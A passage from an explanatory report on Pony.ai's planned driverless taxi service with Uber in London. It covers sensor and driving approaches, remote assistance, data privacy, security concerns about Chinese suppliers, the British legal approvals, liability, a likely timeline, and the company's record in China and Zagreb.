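Wayve, Uber's other supplier in London, took the opposite approach. It trains one large neural network to turn sensor data, mainly from cameras, into a driving path. The system needs only an ordinary navigation route, not a centimetre-accurate map of each street. Wayve's engineers have argued for years that a system that has learned to drive in general, as a person does, can drive in a new city without all of it being mapped first.

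This is appealing in London, where utility companies often dig up the roads. A robotaxi that relies on a detailed map has to detect when the map is out of date and drive safely until someone updates it. Cameras are also cheap, and carmakers already fit them to ordinary cars. Browning reported that Wayve's London rides with Uber use 15 modified Ford Mustang Mach-Es, and the company also sells its software to carmakers for private cars. That software would be harder to sell if it needed several lidars on the roof.

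Pony.ai's approach has its own advantages. Lidar measures the width of the gap beside the van, whereas a camera-based system must infer it from images, which is harder at night or in the rain. A map shows the junction behind the stopped bus before any sensor can detect it. Engineers may also find faults more easily in a system with separate stages than in a single large network, where the cause can be spread over millions of numbers. With separate stages, they can check whether a car that misjudged the van measured the speed wrongly or predicted the wrong reaction.

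The two approaches have become more similar. Both companies train their software in learned simulators, and Wayve's software can use radar and lidar where a carmaker fits them. In 2025 Nissan showed a prototype with Wayve's software that had cameras, radars and one lidar. So far Pony.ai's method has the stronger record of operating without a driver, while Wayve's has been tested far more in London.

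### Remote assistance

If the van has broken down and the only way past it crosses the centre line, the car sends images to the operations centre and requests advice. An assistant may confirm that the van isn't moving and suggest a path. The car itself checks for oncoming traffic before taking that path.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires remote help in a British pilot to be "limited to advice only". One good reason for this limit is delay on the mobile network. A car at 20 miles an hour travels about four and a half metres in half a second, so a person steering it remotely would always be reacting to an out-of-date view of the street. A delay of a few seconds matters less when the remote worker is only giving advice about, for example, a stationary van.

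Whether one assistant could cover 30 cars in London, the ratio Lou expected, depends mostly on how often the cars request help. Suppose each car requests help once an hour and each request takes 90 seconds to handle. Thirty cars then produce 45 minutes of work an hour. Requests arrive at random, so in the standard queueing model they would wait four and a half minutes on average for a single assistant. If ten assistants shared 300 cars, each would have the same workload, but the average wait would fall to about 11 seconds because somebody would usually be free.

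So a small fleet needs more staff per car than a large one. Pony.ai could solve this by having one centre serve several cities, but people outside Britain would then be watching live video from London streets. The staff in this example also have little spare capacity. If narrow streets made the cars need help a third more often, requests would arrive as fast as the staff could handle them, and the queue would keep growing.

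A sudden surge in requests can have the same effect. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars sent requests at the same time for staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo later said that the backlog had delayed its replies, and cars stood still in the road while they waited.

A car that loses its connection completely can still drive, because the driving software runs on its own computer. However, it cannot get remote help with unusual situations, and passengers cannot reach anyone through the help button. An operator has to decide in advance whether a disconnected car should finish its trip, stop at the next suitable place or stop after a set time. Pony.ai does not appear to have published its choice for London. British officials will expect to see the plan, along with tests of delay, bandwidth and coverage. A sensible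 test would include the Rotherhithe Tunnel and the streets around a football ground when a match ends.

### What the cars record

A Gen-7 car has to film the people it passes in order to drive. Its cameras capture faces, number plates and shop fronts, and its lidar records the shape of the street. Under the Department for Transport's guidance, a driverless service also needs CCTV or another form of monitoring in the cabin. Uber knows who booked the ride and where the passenger went. Together, these records could show that a particular woman travelled from King's Cross to the Royal London Hospital on a Thursday evening and was on crutches.

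The car probably keeps only some of this. If each of its 14 cameras recorded compressed video at five megabits a second, together they would produce about 31 gigabytes an hour, or some 500 gigabytes over a 16-hour day. Sending it all over a mobile network would be slow and expensive, so a company would normally upload short clips of interesting events and copy anything else it wanted by cable at the depot, where the fleet partner's staff work.

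Pony.ai does not appear to have said where it would store recordings from London. British data protection law lets companies transfer personal data abroad if they meet certain conditions, and the guidance asks applicants to identify such transfers. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, regards the use of personal data in self-driving cars as high-risk, so the guidance strongly advises companies to consider formally assessing the effects on privacy.

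Storing the recordings in Britain would be reassuring, but it would not prevent access from abroad. Pony.ai has headquarters in Guangzhou and in Fremont, California, and its engineers need examples from London to improve the software. Someone in Guangzhou with a password for a server in Slough could open the recordings without leaving China. Where the files are stored matters less than who can open them, whether the company blurs faces first, and whether anyone outside the company checks the access logs.

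### The security case against Chinese systems

Opponents of Chinese suppliers fear that the cars will collect information for the Chinese state and that someone in China could stop or misuse them. A summary of the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* from Senator Bernie Moreno's office (2026) argues that China's intelligence laws would let Beijing exploit the data, and it warns of "remote takeover of vehicles on American roads".

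The Chinese government has some of the same worries about foreign companies. *Smartphones on wheels*, a study from the Warsaw think tank OSW, describes Chinese regulators' concern that data from millions of vehicles could reveal traffic around military units or allow mass face recognition. Four hundred robotaxis each driving 150 kilometres a day would together cover 60,000 kilometres a day, about four times the length of London's roads. Much street imagery is already public, but it is months or years old, and companies have blurred the faces.

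The United States has gone furthest. A Commerce Department rule finalised in January 2025 bars the sale of connected cars that use automated driving software from companies under Chinese control, starting with model year 2027, and restricts connectivity hardware from model year 2030. A June letter from the Office of Congresswoman Debbie Dingell (2026) cites surveillance and remote access to vehicle functions as the reasons for the rule. The letter concerns an authorisation for Volvo, which is mostly owned by the Chinese group Geely, to keep selling connected cars in America, so the rule allows exceptions.

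On 3 December 2026, members of both parties and both houses of Congress announced an agreement on a law to ban Chinese vehicles (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The bans would take effect in phases from January 2027 (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026). In an earlier account of the bill, Just Auto put the minimum penalty at $1.5 million per violation. Uber is therefore bringing to London a car that it could not realistically offer in the United States.

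Protecting American carmakers is an open aim of this legislation, so Britain can't treat the ban as a purely technical judgement. Some of the claims behind it are also stronger than the engineering supports. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, warned Congress that China could turn off every Chinese lidar on command. But a lidar normally sends its data by cable to the car's computer and has no mobile connection of its own, so an attacker would need a way in through the car or a fault planted in advance.

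The mobile connection is a more plausible weak point. A witness told a House of Commons committee that China could shut off vehicles without much difficulty because they all contain cellular modules, which connect them to the mobile network. Chinese companies lead the world market for these modules, so keeping Pony.ai out would not remove the risk from other cars in London. A robotaxi fleet is still a special case because it takes instructions from a single operator and has no drivers to push a stopped car out of a junction.

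British politicians objected to Chinese robotaxis before Pony.ai announced its London plan, when Uber and Lyft proposed to bring in cars from the Chinese company Baidu. In The House's *Who's Behind The Wheel Of Self-Driving Taxis?* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel worried that the Chinese state could obtain information on Hong Kongers, Tibetans and Uyghurs living in Britain. He also wanted the country where the cars operate to control any emergency switch. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted the government to block any pilot that used Chinese technology. Alessandro Arduino, a lecturer at King's College London, thought the switch was less urgent than protecting the data from malicious actors.

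The article cites a real case from Oslo, where a security check found that 300 electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong were sending data to China. Yutong said it needed the data to optimise the buses' performance. Norwegian officials blocked the transfer, said they had dealt with the possibility of a remote shutdown, and kept the buses. The case was evidence of a capability, not of hostile use, and it suggests that a transport authority has options between accepting a supplier's word and banning its vehicles.

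Uber said it works with partners from any country only if they meet its own standards and "fully comply with all applicable laws on safety, security, and privacy". The government promised rigorous safety and cyber-security assessments. Baidu had earlier denied links to the Chinese state and military. Pony.ai does not appear to have replied publicly to the British critics. In their responses, neither Uber nor the government explained what would happen if Chinese law required a company to hand over data that British law protects.

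The involvement of Verne, a Croatian brand, may make the cars look more European than they are. O'Malley, in *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London*, pointed out that Pony.ai supplies both the car and the software for Verne's service in Zagreb. A local operator offers some protection if it controls the depot, the stored recordings and the ability to disconnect the cars, but very little if Pony.ai can still send new software directly to them.

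### How the British tests would apply

The Department for Transport's guidance applies the same tests to every applicant for a driverless pilot, wherever its technology comes from. Officials assess the vehicle against two United Nations regulations, one on cyber security and one on software updates. The operator must compare its own defences with a framework from the government's National Cyber Security Centre and supply evidence. It must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours of learning of them.

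The personnel tests begin with a risk assessment for every role in an operations centre, depot or customer support office. A cleaner with no access to the computers needs less scrutiny than an assistant who can advise a car on its path or watch passengers on video. Evidence may include training, working hours and criminal record checks, and officials can set stricter requirements for powerful roles. Operators must also log who enters secure areas and plan for insiders who mean harm.

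These measures work well against a hacker in another country or an angry employee in the depot, but less well against a supplier acting under pressure from its own government. Secure updating, for example, ensures that new software comes from Pony.ai and that nobody has altered it on the way, but a harmful update that Pony.ai had approved would pass that check. Officials can demand advance notice of certain software changes, but Gen-7's software is too large and changes too often for anyone to inspect every line.

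Under a stronger arrangement, a British company would hold the keys for releasing updates, try each update on a few cars first, and store the recordings, giving Pony.ai access only to approved extracts. This would slow software improvements and add staff to a business that makes perhaps £30 a car per day. It would probably be justified for hundreds of driverless cars, but hardly for twenty test cars with safety drivers who could take over and move them.

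In November 2026, *China and the UK economy* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called for stronger regulation of data traffic between connected vehicles in Britain and foreign entities. Its summary did not propose an American-style ban on Chinese cars. The same week, more than a dozen members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to assess the security risk from cars made by BYD, China's largest electric carmaker, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026). EU restrictions could also affect the partners' service in Zagreb.

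The committee also criticised the government for inconsistent and unexplained decisions about Chinese companies, such as its rejection of Ming Yang's wind turbines after years of negotiation. For buyers of London's robotaxis, how much notice the government gives may matter as much as what it decides. When Britain decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, it gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to do so. A robotaxi bought today would probably wear out within a notice period that long, but a decision as abrupt as the one on Ming Yang could leave its owner without any permitted software to drive it.

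## What British law requires at each stage

The legal requirements for a robotaxi in Britain depend on who is responsible for the driving. With a safety driver in charge, Pony.ai can test a car in London under the ordinary rules of the road. It can also carry paying passengers if the car, the driver and the booking company hold the licences that any minicab service needs. Once the driver's seat is empty, the car needs several approvals from national agencies, and Transport for London (TfL) can block the service.

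The legal route to driverless operation rests on two Acts of Parliament. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 created an official list of vehicles that can drive themselves and makes insurers pay for accidents that listed vehicles cause. The much broader Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. The government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

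Part 5 of the 2024 Act, which covers permits for passenger services, took effect early so that companies could run pilots. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), it took effect on 15 May 2026, except for section 84 and some of section 89. Regulations setting out the procedure took effect the same day, and applications for pilots opened on 22 May.

### Testing with a safety driver

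Pony.ai's first cars in London will almost certainly run under the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* for trials. A company needs a roadworthy car, insurance, and a driver who is ready, able and willing to take control, but no permit or bond. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, confirmed that this was still the position in June.

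The code is guidance, and the department revised it that month to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers. Under the 2023 edition, a company should tell the government about its trial, contact the police and TfL, and publish a shortened version of its safety case. TfL can advise on routes and roadworks but can't refuse a trial. A borough that considers a trial unsuitable can only suggest an alternative. Failing to follow the code is not an offence, but a court may take it into account after a crash.

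The code also recommends a data recorder that logs the car's speed, what the steering and brakes are doing, and whether a person or the software is in control, at least ten times a second. It should keep at least the 30 seconds before an incident and the 15 seconds after. At 20 miles an hour, the car travels about 270 metres in the 30 seconds before the incident, which is usually enough to show when the software could have detected the hazard and when the safety driver reacted.

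The safety driver is responsible for the car even while the software is steering. The code recommends choosing someone with several years' experience of that type of vehicle, and the usual bans on drink-driving and phone use apply. The safety driver may legally be outside the car if they can take control from there. However, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), the current British standard for trial safety cases, covers only trials with the safety driver on board.

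Suppose a Pony.ai car under test pulls out round a van and knocks down a cyclist. The police would treat the safety driver as the driver, and could seek a prosecution for careless driving if she should have stopped the car. The cyclist could claim against her and her employer, and the compulsory insurance would pay if the claim succeeded. But the cyclist would normally have to prove that somebody was at fault, and it would be much easier to show that the safety driver was looking away than that Pony.ai had put unsafe software on the road.

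### Supervised rides for paying passengers

To carry passengers under the Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998, the car, the driver and the company that takes the booking each need a licence from TfL. Uber already takes bookings in London under such a licence. Each Pony.ai car would need a vehicle licence, and each safety driver a private hire driver's licence.

TfL also has to approve changes to a licensed car. In *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis as rollout looms*, TfL said it would have to be assured that modifications "present no additional risk to the travelling public". So TfL can examine the roof lidars on a car with a driver, but it has no duty to examine a vehicle's modifications in a driverless pilot.

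Popa (2026) pointed out in September, in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, that Wayve and Uber use the private hire route for their London rides. Such a service must by law have a licensed driver, however well the software drives. To remove the driver, the partners would have to go through the whole approval process for a pilot, and months of successful supervised rides would count only as evidence.

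Supervised rides could also run under a permit that the 2024 Act allows for passenger services in cars still on trial. Private hire law would then not apply to the car, but the safety driver would still need a taxi or private hire driver's licence, though not necessarily one from London. Such a permit also needs TfL's consent, so Pony.ai would gain little from it unless its cars failed to meet the private hire rules.

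After a crash, the rules are much the same as in testing. The safety driver is legally the driver, and an injured person normally has to prove fault. The insurance must cover carrying passengers for payment, which an ordinary policy does not. TfL can also act against the licences.

From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "driverless", "self-driving" and "autonomous" to market a vehicle's abilities to the British public unless the government has listed or authorised it as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons. Uber could not then advertise supervised rides as autonomous. "Robotaxi" isn't among the protected words, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think an unlisted car can legally drive itself.

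### The four approvals for a driverless pilot

The table lists what a Pony.ai car would need before it could carry a passenger in London without a safety driver.

| Approval | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval and registration | Confirms that the car meets technical standards and puts it on the national register | Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) for approval; Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency for registration |
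| Vehicle special order | Exempts the car from rules that it cannot obey without a driver | VCA, for the Transport Secretary |
| Listing under the 2018 Act | Recognises the car as able to drive itself safely and lawfully | Transport Secretary, on a recommendation after the assessment |
| Automated passenger service (APS) permit | Allows the service to carry passengers outside taxi and private hire law | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), for the Transport Secretary, with TfL's consent |

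Before applying, the company has to discuss its plans with the agencies, which may ask to see the car drive. The Department for Transport expects "significant" contact at this stage and sets no time limit for it.

Vehicle approval covers the car as a machine, including its brakes, lights and crash protection. A manufacturer can get approval for a whole design, or an owner can have cars approved one at a time. The ordinary Toyota bZ4X is already on sale in Britain, so Pony.ai might need further approval only for what it has added. The Arcfox may need approval for the whole car. A car built without a steering wheel would probably fail under current rules, but all three Gen-7 models are adapted from ordinary cars.

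The special order is necessary because much of British vehicle law was written for vehicles with somebody in them. Regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, for example, bans leaving a vehicle unattended unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel would break this rule each time it stopped at a red light. Pony.ai would have to identify each rule its car can't obey, explain why, and propose another way to keep people safe. The order then names the individual cars and sets conditions for their use.

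Before a car can be listed, the Transport Secretary must believe that it can drive itself safely, and is legally allowed to, in at least some circumstances. Officials can limit the listing to certain streets or exclude driving in snow. The government had not yet listed any vehicle when the law firm DAC Beachcroft described the scheme in mid-2026.

The Transport Secretary can decide whether to grant both the special order and the listing, and the department does not guarantee that any application will succeed. A government worried about a Chinese driving system could therefore refuse Pony.ai at this stage without passing a new law, although it would need reasons that could withstand a legal challenge. Ministers have at least as much control over the plan as TfL, although TfL's consent has had far more public attention.

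The APS permit concerns the service more than the car. Its holder must be of good repute, have enough money, and show that it can run the service competently and keep passengers safe. DVSA reads the plans, visits the operations centre and inspects the cars. It must also consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service would substantially affect. The government currently charges no fee for the permit.

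Pony.ai, Uber or a fleet partner could apply for the permit, and the holder would be responsible for its contractors. If Verne held the permit, it would be responsible to DVSA for the help button in Uber's app as well as for its own cleaners. A newly formed British company would also have to prove its financial standing in its own name, perhaps with a guarantee from a richer partner.

Under the 2024 Act, officials deciding on a permit must consider how much they would learn from the service about carrying older and disabled passengers. The permit holder must also publish reports on what it does for these passengers. The applicant should therefore have a plan for getting the woman on crutches from the earlier example to the hospital door if the car can't stop close enough.

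### What the car has to prove

In a pilot, the driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK government consultation on the standard, explained that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions had also considered requiring cars to match a driver who never causes an accident, or to be safer overall than the average driver.

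In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. People in government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous but could easily describe such a driver as someone who, for example, anticipates hazards and drives at the right speed for the conditions.

DVSA, which also runs Britain's driving tests, has worked with the VCA to turn the standard into behaviours based on the framework DVSA's examiners use. The agencies apply these when they assess a special order. For example, they can check whether a car meeting a van between parked cars anticipates the problem, slows down and pulls in at a sensible place. The standard doesn't include a crash rate, which is practical because Pony.ai has no driverless miles in Britain from which to calculate one.

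A test drive is unlikely to expose rare failures. If a system caused a serious crash once every million miles, a 500-mile test would have about a one in 2,000 chance of including one. The application therefore depends heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

For the van, Pony.ai might claim in its safety case that the car always leaves room to stop if the van keeps coming. It would have to explain how the software does this and support the explanation with simulations, track tests and recordings from supervised driving in London. The VCA would look for gaps in the argument, such as a simulator in which vans never speed up. It also audits how Pony.ai develops and monitors its software, and runs some of its own tests to see whether the car behaves as the company predicts.

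Much of this assessment follows a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which the government expects to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. An applicant may propose a different test if it can show the test is equivalent. This should help Pony.ai, which has plenty of evidence from China in forms that Chinese regulators accept. It would still have to show why that evidence applies to British roads, where cars drive on the left.

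The operator also needs an emergency plan that covers how firefighters can stop the car from moving, where its high-voltage cables run, how to free trapped passengers, and how those passengers will get home. A human driver could explain some of this at the roadside. Without one, firefighters have to know it before they arrive or get it from the operations centre.

### TfL's six weeks

DVSA cannot grant a permit for a service like a taxi or minicab without the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it would carry passengers. In London that means TfL. If DVSA is content for an application to proceed, it sends TfL a written request, and TfL has six weeks to answer, counting the day of the request. A request sent on Monday 1 March 2027 would need an answer by Sunday 11 April.

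TfL must either consent or refuse. The law treats it as having consented if it misses the deadline or refuses without giving written reasons. If it refuses with written reasons, DVSA cannot grant the permit and the application ends. Even if TfL consents, DVSA may refuse the permit for its own reasons.

TfL can't formally approve a service on conditions, such as running only at night or with half as many cars. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the UK government's guidance for local authorities, explains that TfL has to negotiate such changes before DVSA makes the request. These earlier talks have no deadline, and most of the real decisions will probably be made in them. TfL has six weeks to answer the request, and an applicant who skipped the talks to save time would risk a refusal.

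The 2024 Act sets no criteria for the decision. The guidance suggests that authorities consider how well a service fits local transport policy, how many cars it will use, where they will pick people up, and what they will do between trips. TfL (2025) commits in its policy on automated vehicles to managing new services in a way that supports the mayor's Healthy Streets approach, which favours walking, cycling and public transport. A fleet that drew passengers from buses and drove around empty could fail on that ground even if it was safe.

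The VCA and DVSA judge whether the car can drive itself safely and legally, so TfL does not have to. The Act does not prevent TfL from citing road danger, one of the criteria discussed in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). But a refusal based only on doubts about the software would be hard to defend if the national agencies had tested it and were satisfied. TfL would have a stronger case if it gave reasons about particular streets, such as where cars would stop outside King's Cross.

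The Act gives applicants no specific right of appeal against a refusal. Pony.ai could use TfL's complaints procedure or ask for judicial review, in which a court would decide whether the refusal was lawful, not whether it was the best choice. Either could easily take longer than revising the proposal and reapplying.

Connick explained why TfL consents to these services but does not license them. The Law Commissions had found that the existing categories did not suit driverless cars. For example, the difference between renting a car from a car club and booking a minicab disappears when the rented car can drive itself to the destination. The Commissions also wanted one body with the necessary expertise to apply the same safety standards across the country.

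Consent also gives TfL some control over growth. If Pony.ai started with 20 cars and later wanted 100, it would have to ask for a change to the permit, and TfL would have another six weeks to say yes or no. An increase from 100 to 400 would need a third decision. For a fleet partner, this means a permit for a small fleet may not lead to one for a large fleet. But the regulations give TfL no power to withdraw its consent for cars already in service.

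Getting consent is simpler in London than in some other places because TfL licenses minicabs in every borough. A service needs consent wherever it operates, which includes everywhere it carries passengers. In Greater Manchester, ten councils license minicabs separately, so a robotaxi that took passengers from Manchester into Salford would need consent from both councils. A trip from London to Gatwick Airport would also need consent from each licensing authority along the route, while a trip to Heathrow would need only TfL's consent because the airport is inside Greater London.

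### Incidents, suspension and liability

Once a pilot begins, the operator must report serious safety events within 24 hours of learning of them and send a fuller report within 30 days. The special order's conditions list which events count, and officials decide how often the operator must send routine reports.

The permit has its own 24-hour reporting rule, which covers every collision, injuries that need medical attention, vehicle fires, incidents that threaten a passenger's welfare, and near misses that could reasonably have led to a crash. Near-miss reports are useful to officials because a small fleet should have many more near misses than injuries, but the operator can report only the near misses it recognises. Less serious events, such as parking tickets, have no fixed reporting deadline.

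During the pilot period, permits are likely to last 12 to 18 months. The legal maximum is five years, the same as for private hire operators' licences. The holder can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. The holder of a 12-month permit would therefore apply six to ten months into service, possibly before the first winter.

These short permits create a risk for whoever buys the cars. In the earlier example, a £55,000 car had to last five years to cover its cost, and the first permit would cover only 20% to 30% of that time. If London refused a renewal, the buyer could move the cars to another city, but permits are currently just as short in every British city, and right-hand-drive cars would be hard to use in Zagreb, where traffic drives on the right.

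The Transport Secretary can also suspend, change or withdraw a permit early. The grounds appear in a draft, UK government's *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026). According to Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), the only change to the final version was to data sharing. The grounds include:

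- a breach of a permit condition or of a promise made to the Transport Secretary
- a false statement in the application, even an innocent one
- a serious or repeated traffic offence by one car, or similar offences by several
- serious concerns about a car's safety, or a car that is not roadworthy
- serious or repeated disruption to traffic
- an unacceptable delay to an emergency crew

The rule about similar offences suits robotaxis because a software error, unlike a human driver's, can affect a whole fleet. If Gen-7's software misreads the hours on a bus-lane sign, every car in the fleet may be in the wrong lane on the same morning. An industry association asked the government to define "repeated" so that minor offences would not lead to heavy penalties, but the draft leaves this to the Transport Secretary's judgement.

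Normally officials must give notice and hear from the permit holder and TfL before acting. In an urgent case they can suspend the permit first and hear from them afterwards. The holder has 28 days to request an internal review. DVSA cannot yet fine a permit holder for breaking the permit's conditions, because the section of the Act that allows such fines is not in force. It can change the permit instead, for example by keeping the cars off certain streets. Officials can separately revoke the special order if the operator breaks that order's conditions.

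The liability rules change most for the injured person. Under the 2018 Act, when a listed and insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for the injuries and most other damage. The cyclist at Old Street would have to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless. He would receive less if he was partly to blame, for example by riding through a red light.

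The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which could be Pony.ai if the software misjudged the gap, or the fleet partner if the brakes were worn. The companies may spend years arguing over the car's data, but the cyclist does not have to wait for the result. Advice from a remote assistant should not affect his claim, because the car is still driving itself. If a depot worker was driving the car by hand, the cyclist would have to prove fault under the ordinary rules.

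Passengers have no responsibility for how the car drives. Until the full Act takes effect, traffic penalties will go to the car's registered keeper as usual, and in London that may well be the fleet partner. A local company could therefore receive the fine each time Pony.ai's software drove a car into a bus lane, and it would be wise to agree in its contract who pays.

### When the full Act takes effect

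The remaining parts of the 2024 Act will replace the list with a system of authorisation. To be authorised, a car will have to pass a "self-driving test", which requires that it be designed to travel autonomously and able to do so safely and legally. A statement of safety principles will guide the decision on whether a car passes. The government's draft of that statement keeps the standard of a careful and competent driver. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026.

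The Act also defines companies' roles more clearly. An authorised self-driving entity, most likely Pony.ai, will be responsible for how the system drives for as long as the car is in use. A licensed operator will have to detect and deal with problems on journeys without anyone in the driving seat, a role that would suit Verne or another fleet partner. The permit holder, perhaps Uber, will mainly handle passenger matters such as accessibility and complaints. One company can take several roles, and during the pilot period the permit holder and its partners have to cover all of them.

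Companies whose cars break traffic rules will face new civil penalties. The Transport Secretary will have to assess each year how safely authorised vehicles are driving, and independent inspectors will be able to investigate incidents. Permits will probably become compulsory for driverless passenger services and last up to five years, and the government intends to charge for them. Insurers will still have to pay injured people first.

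Connick wrote in June that the government did not intend to change TfL's position, though it would keep the system under review. Critics of that arrangement put their case to the London Assembly.

Late 2027 is possible but leaves little room for delay. In July 2026 the government had still not responded to the evidence it had gathered on how authorisation, enforcement and investigations should work, and more regulations and consultations have to follow. A delay would not stop pilots, since the present rules would continue, but buyers would wait longer for permits that last up to five years.

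### From the first test to the first driverless fare

The law sets no minimum time for any stage, and it does not require a certain number of test miles or a period of supervised passenger rides. The only deadline on the way to a permit is TfL's six-week limit, and TfL can finish sooner. In principle, a company with perfect evidence could go from its first test to its first paid driverless ride within a few months.

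A plausible estimate has to allow time for the evidence. The example below assumes that Pony.ai starts testing in London in early January 2027 and that nothing goes seriously wrong.

| Stage | Assumed length | Limit in law |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping and testing with safety drivers | 6 months | None |
| Talks with the agencies and TfL | During testing | None |
| Assessment by the VCA and DVSA | 4 months | None |
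| TfL's decision on consent | Up to 6 weeks, during the assessment | 6 weeks at most |
| Final checks and opening | 2 weeks | None |

On this schedule, the first paid driverless ride would take place in mid-November 2027, about ten and a half months after the first test. If DVSA asked for TfL's consent only after the agencies had finished their assessment, the date would move to about the end of the year. A refusal with reasons would require a new application, which would probably take several more months.

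Six months of testing is fast. In Zagreb the partners took about five months to go from a paid service with safety drivers to the first driverless journeys, and they had tested before that. London is harder, but Pony.ai can use what it learns in Manchester about British signs and driving on the left. The four months for assessment are closer to a guess, because no London service had used the driverless route by early September 2026 and the agencies may be slower with their first applicants.

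Supervised rides for Uber passengers are not in the table because the law doesn't require them before a pilot. The partners could offer them during the months of testing if TfL licensed the cars and drivers. Skipping these rides would save the cost of their safety drivers, but the partners would then be asking TfL to approve a driverless service when Pony.ai had never carried a passenger in London.

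A pilot that opened in November 2027 would start just as the government hopes to replace the pilot rules. If the rules changed while Pony.ai's application was pending, the company might have to seek authorisation instead of listing, under procedures the government had not settled by July 2026. Pony.ai could avoid this by applying early in 2027, but would then have much less evidence from London. It could also wait for the full Act to take effect, with the chance of a longer permit, but its first paid driverless trip would then probably not come before 2028.

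## Pony.ai's record on public roads in China and Zagreb

Pony.ai has published no results from British roads, so its case to regulators in London will depend heavily on its services elsewhere. It carries paying passengers without a safety driver in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Its far smaller service in Zagreb uses the Gen-7 system and takes bookings through Uber, as the London service would. Almost everything known about the Chinese and Zagreb services comes from Pony.ai and its partners, though some of it can be checked with simple arithmetic.

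### Driverless service in four Chinese cities

By September 2026 Pony.ai's vehicles had driven more than 100 million kilometres autonomously worldwide, over 40 million of them driverless, according to *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026). The release that AAP carried in June 2025 gave a total of 45 million, so more than half of the 100 million kilometres were driven in the following 15 months. The driverless figure is plausible, because 1,000 cars each driving 300 kilometres a day, Lou's figure for a ride-hailing car, would cover 40 million kilometres in about four and a half months. Pony.ai does not say whether these totals include its lorries, which can add distance quickly on motorways, where there are few cyclists.

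*Annual Report 2025* puts the combined commercial service area in the four cities at more than 2,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greater London. Pony.ai gave the same figure for its "operational network" in June 2025, so it is probably loose and may include districts where a safety driver still rides.

Pony.ai's largest service area is in Guangzhou. Under a licence from April 2026, it joined its city-centre zone to the one in Nansha, a newer district to the south, and passengers can now book long trips between them. The connected area is about two thirds the size of Greater London. In Shenzhen, Pony.ai is the only company offering paid driverless rides at the airport, according to *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*. Its Shanghai service is in Pudong, on the eastern side of the city, where it has added newly licensed driverless cars and expects to extend the service to several more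 neighbourhoods.

Pony.ai says its fleet can run 24 hours a day, including during rush hour and in bad weather. In its annual report, the company says its cars kept working through a heavy snowstorm in Beijing when other rides were hard to find. However, the company chose this example itself and did not say how many cars it sent out or how many had to stop.

The service had nearly a million users in China by late March 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. In Shenzhen, it completed more paid trips between New Year and mid-February than in all of 2025. The November filing does not give the number of trips in China, but third-quarter revenue from passenger fares was almost five times that of a year earlier. People are using these cars as ordinary transport.

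Pony.ai's lists of new cities call for more caution, because the company can evidently announce an expansion long before it offers a service that anyone can use. In the annual report, it wrote that it had expanded its "commercial footprint" into Hangzhou and Changsha in March 2026. Eight months later, it listed Hangzhou among the places where deployment had begun.

### From first tests to driverless fares

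Pony.ai took years to remove safety drivers in its first cities. It began testing on public roads in 2017 and opened rides to the public in Guangzhou in 2018. In Beijing, it started road tests in 2018, charged its first fares in November 2021 with safety drivers on board, and began charging for driverless rides in about September 2023. In Shanghai, it offered public test rides in 2021 and received permission to charge for driverless rides in July 2025.

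It is harder to tell how long Pony.ai took in Guangzhou and Shenzhen because the authorities there opened one district after another. It took more than four years in Guangzhou, since it still had safety drivers on board when it first charged fares there in 2022. In Shenzhen, where it set up a local business in April 2021, it probably took at most four and a half years.

Pony.ai spent much of that time waiting for rules. No Chinese city had a procedure for driverless fares in 2018, so these periods reflect how fast regulators moved as well as how fast the software improved. Once the rules existed, Pony.ai moved much faster, though it was introducing a new car on streets it already knew. It began testing Gen-7 cars on roads in Guangdong, the province that contains Guangzhou and Shenzhen, in June 2025, and by late November it was charging for driverless rides in those cars in three cities.

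Zagreb is a closer comparison for London than China is, because Pony.ai will know the car but not the streets. Parodi (2026) reported in *Uber, Autonomous Mobility Firms to Launch Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxis* that road tests in Zagreb were under way by 26 March 2026. Driverless journeys for invited passengers followed in September. By 18 November, almost eight months after 26 March, Pony.ai had not reported any paid driverless rides there. The earlier example allowed ten and a half months between the first test in London and the first paid driverless ride, which is not generous given the pace in Zagreb, a smaller and easier city.

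### Ten cars in Zagreb

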